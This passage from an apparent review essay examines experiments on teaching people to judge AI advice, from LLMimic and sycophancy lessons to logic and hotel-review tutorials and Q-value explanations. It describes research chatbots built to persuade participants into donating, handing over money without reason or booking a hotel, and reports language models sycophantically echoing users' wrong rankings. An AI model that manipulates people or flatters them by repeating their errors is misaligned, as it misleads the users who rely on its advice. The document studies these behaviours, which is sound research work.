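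This is some evidence that a short explanation of how language models work can make people read more critically. It can't show that the explanation helped them find wrong answers, because contradictions were equally common in right and wrong responses, so someone who rejected every contradictory response would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. The main analysis also didn't separately test whether the videos changed people's reactions to right answers and to wrong answers, since the researchers had chosen questions most people couldn't answer.

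Noticing contradictions is probably more useful outside the experiment, because at least one of two contradictory claims must be false. But people who saw the machine video still agreed with more than half of the contradictory responses.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried a more active lesson in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. They randomly assigned 274 American adults to watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI or to use LLMimic, a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. Players first predict the next word in a text, then imitate sample answers, then choose between two responses based on which earns a higher reward. The tutorial also shows how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade people.

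Immediately afterwards, each participant talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to the charity Save the Children, hand over money for no stated reason, or book a particular hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42 per cent lower after the tutorial than after the video. If half of the people who watched the video had given in, for example, about 37 per cent of those who did the tutorial would have. The 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.35 to 0.96, so the effect could be much smaller.

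People can become better at resisting persuasion without becoming better at recognizing wrong answers. The chatbot's estimated success fell for the charity as well as for the unexplained request for money, even though donating to a charity isn't a mistake. This looks more like a greater reluctance to agree in general than a better ability to tell good requests from bad ones. Among those who paid, people who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity on average than those who had watched the video ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the unexplained request ($43.18 against $60.82).

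The researchers see this as a sign that the tutorial made people more selective. But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the groups who paid may have differed in other ways.

It is also unclear which part of the tutorial worked. Participants might have resisted because they understood how developers train language models, or because they had just seen examples of manipulation. Their trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so the change in trust doesn't show which explanation is right.

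Caution can also affect whether people ask a question at all. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested two short lessons in a trial that analysed 592 Australian adults without a university education. People who watched an animation were less willing to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk health problems than people who saw a set of images (an average of 2.42 versus 2.69 out of 5). Such caution may be sensible when a mistake could be dangerous, but it doesn't help people judge the answer if they do ask.

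### A lesson on sycophancy

A lesson can also change what the AI produces. Language models are often sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with users or echo their views even when the users are wrong. If a user gives a chatbot their own answer first, the chatbot may repeat their error and seem to confirm it. That agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right, as were the matching verdicts in Mishra and colleagues' car-price experiment.

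Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested whether people could learn to prevent this. Their 60 participants were 50 years old on average and had little experience with chatbots. In each of four tasks, they ranked items for an imagined survival scenario, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. They did two tasks before a lesson and two after.

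All participants watched a short video about AI literacy and sycophancy. The 28 people in the control group then watched a second video with five general tips on writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned more about sycophancy and got five tips for avoiding it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of prompts, asking for criticism and asking for evidence. The experiment therefore compares two lessons and can't show whether either is better than none.

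The researchers scored each ranking against one by experts, giving more weight to the higher places. In the standard version of this score, first place has a weight of 1 and sixth place 0.36. The type of lesson didn't significantly affect the accuracy of people's final rankings, and accuracy didn't change significantly after the lessons. The only significant predictor of how accurate someone's final ranking would be was the accuracy of their first.

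People who began with a worse ranking also got worse advice from the chatbot. Each additional item in a user's first ranking that the experts had not selected was associated with about 0.26 more such items in the chatbot's recommendation. The lesson on sycophancy did not significantly reduce how often the chatbot repeated these items (p = 0.712), but it did make the chatbot less likely to rank them in the same positions as the user had. The odds of a matching position were about a quarter of those expected from the control group's change (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.73).

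This is a limited success, because the chatbot is still wrong if it moves a useless item from second place to fourth. The reported results show only that the chatbot copied the user's order less closely, although Koyuturk and colleagues claim in their abstract that the lesson improved its advice. On a related measure of how similar the two orders were, the group that learned about sycophancy started with more copying than the control group, so part of its later drop may have been a return to normal.

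The researchers suggest that some of the copying may happen because items the user has already listed are more likely to appear again as the model continues the text, rather than because of a tendency to please the user. If so, telling the model to be critical may not be enough while the user's list is still in the conversation. People could ask for a ranking before revealing their own, but the experiment didn't test that strategy by itself.

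### How long do the effects last?

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of the lesson, when any warning was still fresh. The workshop study waited two days, so it shows that pupils could remember and apply what they had practised for that long, but not for a month. Evidence on training for teachers is similarly limited. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, note that most of it comes from self-ratings, knowledge tests and interviews, which reveal little about what teachers later do. They instead examined more than 17,000 messages, spread over 18 months, from chatbots that educators built during a course.

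The closest available test after a longer delay used deepfakes, which are realistic fake images made with AI. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) describes an experiment with five kinds of short lesson, including a text, a game and practice with feedback. Two weeks later, people who had taken a lesson were still better on average than the control group at telling deepfakes from real images, but the differences were no longer statistically significant. The benefit may have faded, or the follow-up may have been unable to detect a smaller benefit.

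The experiment also tested whether the lessons made people reject more real images, the equivalent of under-reliance. It found no evidence of this at either point, although the tests were too imprecise to rule it out. Spotting a fake image is a different skill from checking a chatbot's reasoning, so these results are only a rough guide to how long the effects of a lesson about AI advice would last. People may also forget a warning and a checking procedure at different rates. If they remember that AI makes mistakes but forget how to check its answers, a lesson that at first helped them tell right answers from wrong ones could later leave them only more suspicious.

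## Does practice with a model's errors teach more than a description of how it works?

Practice may explain why the French school workshop seemed more useful than the text about ChatGPT. But in two earlier experiments, adults who practised with an AI system's errors and got feedback did not do detectably better afterwards than adults who did the same tasks without feedback. In a newer experiment, playing the part of a language model in training made people harder to persuade, but apparently no better at telling good requests from bad ones. None of the three experiments compared practice with a description of the same material, so they don't show directly which teaches more.

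### Do lessons help only some people?

Before ChatGPT appeared, Chiang and Yin (2022) studied how short lessons on machine learning affect laypeople's reliance on models, in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. He et al. quote a conclusion, apparently from this study, that tutorials in a suitable form "can help some people rely on ML models more appropriately". They also describe another experiment by Chiang, in which a brief lesson warned people that a model may be less accurate on cases unlike those it learned from. The lesson reduced over-reliance on the model in such cases.

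In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) remark that AI literacy lessons have succeeded only for people with certain characteristics. They don't name the characteristics or cite a study for the remark. Yin also co-wrote the 2022 study, so the remark isn't independent confirmation. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that carefully designed training can reduce inappropriate reliance, without limiting the claim to certain people.

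A lesson that helps only some people could still be worth giving, as long as teachers know who those people are and the lesson doesn't harm the rest. But differences between groups of learners often appear by chance. If researchers test ten unrelated characteristics for a lesson that does nothing, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will seem to matter at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A difference is more convincing when researchers predict who will benefit and a new experiment supports the prediction.

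### A tutorial on people's own mistakes

The tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing*, a 2023 experiment with logic problems, appears to have helped some people and harmed others. People who overestimated their own performance had relied too little on AI advice, and the tutorial was meant to test whether showing people their mistakes would correct this.

The 249 participants answered 16 multiple-choice problems. For each, they read a short argument, chose one of four answers, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. They did a test set of six problems, then four practice problems, then another test set of six. The AI was right on four of the six problems in each test set and on two of the four practice problems.

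About half of the participants got feedback on the four practice problems. The tutorial showed them the right answer and, if they had chosen a different one, explained why it was right and theirs was wrong. The other participants did the same problems without feedback. Some participants in each group also saw an explanation of the AI's advice, which highlighted the five parts of the text that carried the most weight in the model.

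The fairest comparison is between the randomly assigned groups on the second test set. Neither the tutorial nor the highlights, alone or together, significantly affected accuracy or reliance. The sample was large enough to detect a moderate effect reliably, but could have missed a small one. Only 28.3 per cent of the people who saw the highlights rated their helpfulness positively.

He and colleagues then looked separately at people who had taken the tutorial and misjudged their score on the first test set. The table shows how these people did before and after the tutorial.

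| | Underestimated their score (37 people): before | After | Overestimated their score (50 people): before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | 68% | 45% | 24% | 36% |
| Kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice | 72% | 30% | 29% | 52% |

If the tutorial caused these changes, it made overconfident people better at following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, and made underconfident people worse at both. He and colleagues explain the lack of an average effect by saying that these opposite effects cancelled out. They suggest the feedback may have led underconfident people to think they were better than the AI. The declines among underconfident people were statistically significant, but the gains among overconfident people did not reach the study's corrected threshold for significance.

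However, the same pattern would appear if the tutorial did nothing. Suppose someone gets three problems out of six right on average and always estimates three. If they happen to get four right in the first set, they count as having underestimated their score and will probably do worse in the second set, and if they get two right, they count as having overestimated it and will probably do better. This is called regression to the mean. The results fit it well, since the two groups were 27 percentage points apart in accuracy on the first set and only 4 points apart on the second.

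The tests behind the table included only people who took the tutorial, so they don't separate its effect from regression to the mean. Comparing overconfident people who took the tutorial with overconfident people who didn't could separate the two.

The apparent improvement in self-assessment has the same weakness. Among the 87 people in the table, the average gap between estimated and actual scores fell from 1.67 problems to 1.14. But the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, so the average gap would probably have fallen anyway.

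He and colleagues also report that better self-assessment accounted for 59.3 per cent of the improvement in accuracy among overconfident people. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because they define self-assessment as a person's estimated score minus their actual score. For example, someone who estimates a score of four both times, but scores two and then four, improves on both measures without changing their opinion of themselves.

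### Debugging a model's explanations

In the logic tutorial, people learned mostly about their own errors. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had people look for errors in the AI's advice and explanations. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or came from people who had never stayed at the hotel. They made a first judgement alone and a final one after seeing the AI's advice. With its advice, the AI highlighted the ten words that most influenced its output according to LIME, so the explanations were feature attributions.

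Participants judged ten reviews, practised on eight and then judged another ten. The AI was right on eight reviews in each set of ten and on four of the eight practice reviews. The highlights were useful for finding the right answer on four of the practice reviews. For practice, 177 people did a debugging exercise. They changed the colour of any highlight they thought was wrong and said whether the AI's advice was correct. They then learned whether it was and which highlights they had failed to fix. The other 57 participants judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

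The published results for the debugging groups give their accuracy and how often their final answers agreed with the AI. Because every set contained eight correct and two wrong pieces of advice, these two figures are enough to work out how often people accepted each kind. If h is the rate for correct advice and f the rate for wrong advice, then:

accuracy = 0.8h + 0.2(1 − f)

agreement = 0.8h + 0.2f

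Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.63 and agreement from 0.68 to 0.66, which gives the following rates. The rates for wrong advice could be off by two or three percentage points because of rounding.

| | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (h) | 72% | 68% |
| Wrong advice accepted (f) | 53% | 58% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −0.32 | −0.33 |

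He and colleagues describe the result as a fall in reliance, and people did switch to the AI's advice less often when it disagreed with their first answer (34 per cent of the time before the exercise and 28 per cent after it). But they could also agree with the AI without switching, and across all reviews their threshold for accepting advice barely changed, while their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice (d′) fell. That fall is about twice its standard error if every decision is treated as independent, and rounding adds further uncertainty.

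Tiredness, rather than debugging, may have caused this fall. The changes did not differ significantly between the debugging groups and the people who practised without feedback, and participants spent an average of 51 minutes on a study that the researchers had expected to take 30.

The researchers suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early put people off its advice. They had varied the order of the practice reviews to test this. In the group that saw the worst examples first, people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice 43 per cent of the time before the exercise and 29 per cent after it. But the order had no significant effect overall. On the final set, 14 of the 60 people who saw the best examples first reached at least 80 per cent accuracy without simply copying the AI, compared with 9 of the 58 who saw the worst first and 11 of the 57 who got no feedback. These differences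 are so small that they could easily be due to chance.

The exercise may also have taught people the wrong lesson about explanations. The researchers used guidelines for recognizing fake reviews to decide which highlights needed fixing. In one example, participants read that the AI had marked the word "Hotel" as a sign of deception, although it is usually a neutral word. Even if the word is neutral in hotel reviews, a LIME highlight estimates what influenced the model. If the model did treat "Hotel" as a sign of deception, the highlight was correct, and changing its colour made the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

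People who learned this lesson would expect a good explanation to match human reasoning. The practitioners whom Kaur and colleagues surveyed already expected this, which led some of them to accept a faulty model because its charts made sense. A debugging exercise could avoid this problem by having participants judge separately whether the word influenced the model and whether it should have.

### Too many errors to learn from?

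Both exercises showed people more errors than the AI normally made. The AI was right on half of the practice problems in each experiment, but on two-thirds of the logic test problems and 80 per cent of the hotel reviews. A lesson about errors needs to include some, but learners who see only four or eight examples can't tell that the teacher chose them to show mistakes, and may conclude that the AI is worse than it is. Teachers could explain how they chose the examples and how often the AI is usually right.

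Most participants didn't need to trust the AI less. They averaged 56.9 per cent on the logic problems and 64 per cent on the hotel reviews, but would have scored 66.7 and 80 per cent by copying the AI every time. They could have gained more by accepting its correct advice than by catching its few wrong answers. Both before and after the practice reviews, people estimated on average that the AI had judged 5.8 of ten hotel reviews correctly, when it had judged eight correctly.

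The least accurate quarter of participants gave the AI the lowest estimate, judging that it had been right on 4.7 of the first ten reviews, compared with 6.9 for the most accurate quarter. He and colleagues suggest a link with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate their own performance.

A simpler reason may be that people who lack information about a model's accuracy judge it by how often it agrees with them, as earlier research noted by Lu and colleagues found. If a person and the AI make their errors independently, and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, someone who is right 75 per cent of the time will agree with it on 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65 per cent of reviews. Someone who is right half the time will agree with it on only 50 per cent, and so will get a worse impression of the same AI.

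Feedback should correct this impression, since it shows who was wrong when the person and the AI disagreed. But eight practice reviews may have been too few, especially for the people who most needed to learn that the AI was better than they were, because the AI was wrong on half of those reviews.

Neither experiment compared people with and without an AI background. Participants in the hotel study rated their familiarity with such systems at 2.29 out of 5 on average, and those with higher ratings didn't report significantly more trust in the AI. It is therefore unclear whether data scientists would learn more from such exercises or resist the feedback because they already had fixed ideas about how to read highlights.

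### Playing the part of a language model

More recent lessons teach people about chatbots rather than classifiers. LLMimic, the tutorial that Fan and colleagues tested, also lets people act and see the consequences. When a player chooses a poor continuation of a text, a number called the loss goes up, as it does when a real model makes a bad prediction in training. The player learns which outputs training rewards but doesn't practice deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer.

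After the tutorial, which takes about 15 minutes, people rated themselves from 1 to 7 on ten statements about AI literacy. Their totals averaged 55.22 out of 70, compared with 51.44 for people who watched the video on the history of AI. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a short lesson.

The difference came mainly from statements about technical knowledge. Agreement with "I can explain how AI is trained and modeled from tons of data" averaged 5.51 after the tutorial and 4.41 after the video. People who had done the tutorial also rated themselves higher on choosing tools to program an AI (4.85 against 4.10). They had only picked words and responses from lists, so the higher rating seems to reflect confidence more than skill.

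They did learn something, because they also did better on two factual questions. One asked them to identify the false statement in a list that included the claim that language models are generally reliable sources of indisputable facts.

By contrast, the tutorial made no significant difference to how well people thought they could notice AI influencing their decisions (5.53 against 5.42) or prevent it (5.50 against 5.37), but the next part of the experiment tested these abilities. The table shows how many people gave in to the chatbot's request.

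| The chatbot's request | After the video | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to Save the Children | 41 of 54 (75.9%) | 36 of 52 (69.2%) |
| Hand over money for no stated reason | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 11 of 42 (26.2%) |
| Book a featured hotel | 27 of 45 (60.0%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) |
| All requests | 79 of 133 (59.4%) | 68 of 141 (48.2%) |

None of the three differences was statistically significant by itself. The combined difference was a fall of 11.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of about 23 points to a rise of about half a point, so the unadjusted data are just compatible with no effect. The effect reached significance only when Fan and colleagues adjusted for factors such as education and earlier trust in AI. Participants also knew they would not lose real money, so the effect is on imaginary spending.

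These figures also suggest that the tutorial made people more reluctant to agree, not more selective. The share who gave to the charity exceeded the share who handed over money for no reason by 43.6 percentage points after the video and 43.0 points after the tutorial. If donating counts as a correct response and paying for no reason as a wrong one, d′ (the ability to tell the two requests apart) was 1.16 after the video and 1.14 after the tutorial, while c (the tendency to refuse) rose from −0.12 to 0.07. This is a simplification, since nobody is obliged to donate and different people received each request.

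Fan and colleagues accept that the tutorial may have made people more resistant to persuasion in general, including useful persuasion such as encouragement to exercise. They are more hopeful about the finding that people who had done the tutorial rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful (6.17 against 5.31 out of 7). However, the statement they rated was about having enough information to make an informed decision. They had also spent longer with the chatbot (9.5 minutes on average against 7.0), so they may simply have gathered more information. The experiment doesn't show whether they chose better hotels.

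Literacy scores also had almost no relationship with being persuaded in a model that included trust in AI and the type of request (standardized coefficient −0.04, p = 0.72). How often people used AI and how they rated their expertise before the lesson made no detectable difference either. This last result is weak evidence about AI training, because only one of the 274 participants was a professional AI engineer and only one was an AI researcher.

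The tutorial raised self-rated literacy and seems to have reduced persuasion, but the rise in literacy doesn't explain the drop in persuasion. The tutorial may have worked through its examples of manipulation, or because playing a game made people more alert than watching a video did. An experiment could test the second explanation by having one group play LLMimic and another watch a recording of someone else playing it, so that both groups see the same material but only one practises.

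### Teaching people to question numbers

The proposals based on the robot experiment deal more directly with how people read explanations. Ehsan and colleagues propose teaching the two groups differently.

"The Who in XAI" proposes simulations that contrast correct Q-values with faulty ones for people with an AI background, who assumed that the numbers had a useful method behind them. For people without this background, some of whom took obscure numbers as a sign of intelligence, it proposes examples in which the unreadable numbers are gibberish. It also recommends that AI courses include subjects such as critical data studies, so that students examine their habit of trusting numbers while they are forming it. The paper doesn't aim to eliminate mental shortcuts, because people find it tiring and unsatisfying to think hard about every explanation.

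Ehsan and colleagues did not test these proposals. The debugging exercise resembles them, since it showed people both useful and useless explanations and gave them feedback, and its results are not encouraging. But it isn't a test of the proposals, because it used coloured words instead of numbers and didn't teach people with and without an AI background separately.

Seeing that some unreadable numbers are gibberish would show people that obscurity is no evidence of intelligence, but to tell gibberish from real values they also need a check they can carry out. Suppose a robot has four possible moves and displays a labelled number for each. If the numbers are the Q-values it uses, it will always make the move with the highest number. If they are random, the highest number will match the move only about a quarter of the time, and the chance of ten matches in a row is about one in a million.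 Anyone can do this check without knowing how Q-learning works, but it requires labels, which the robot experiment left out.

Students who know Q-learning could also check whether a value is accurate. Under the rules of the earlier example, a safe route that reaches the food on the third move should have a value of 8.1. If the robot displays 3.0 but reaches the food safely in three moves every time, the value is too low. Checking several routes this way would give students practice in comparing numbers with outcomes, which is also how people test whether a confidence score is calibrated.

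A robot can pass the first check and still be bad at its task, because the check shows only that the numbers determine its moves. All three robots in the original experiment used the same Q-values, so all three would have passed if they had displayed them with labels. A lesson that stopped at the first check could therefore increase the students' faith in the numerical robot, because it would give them a sound reason to believe the numbers without leading them to question the robot's ability.

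To test whether such lessons work, researchers would need to show each group meaningful and meaningless numbers before and after the lesson, and record how often people accept each kind. They would also need comparison groups that practised without feedback, since the hotel study shows how easily a change over time can look like an effect of training. The final test should include a kind of number the lesson didn't cover, because a student who has learned to check Q-values against a robot's moves may still accept a Shapley value of +0.23 without asking what it measures.
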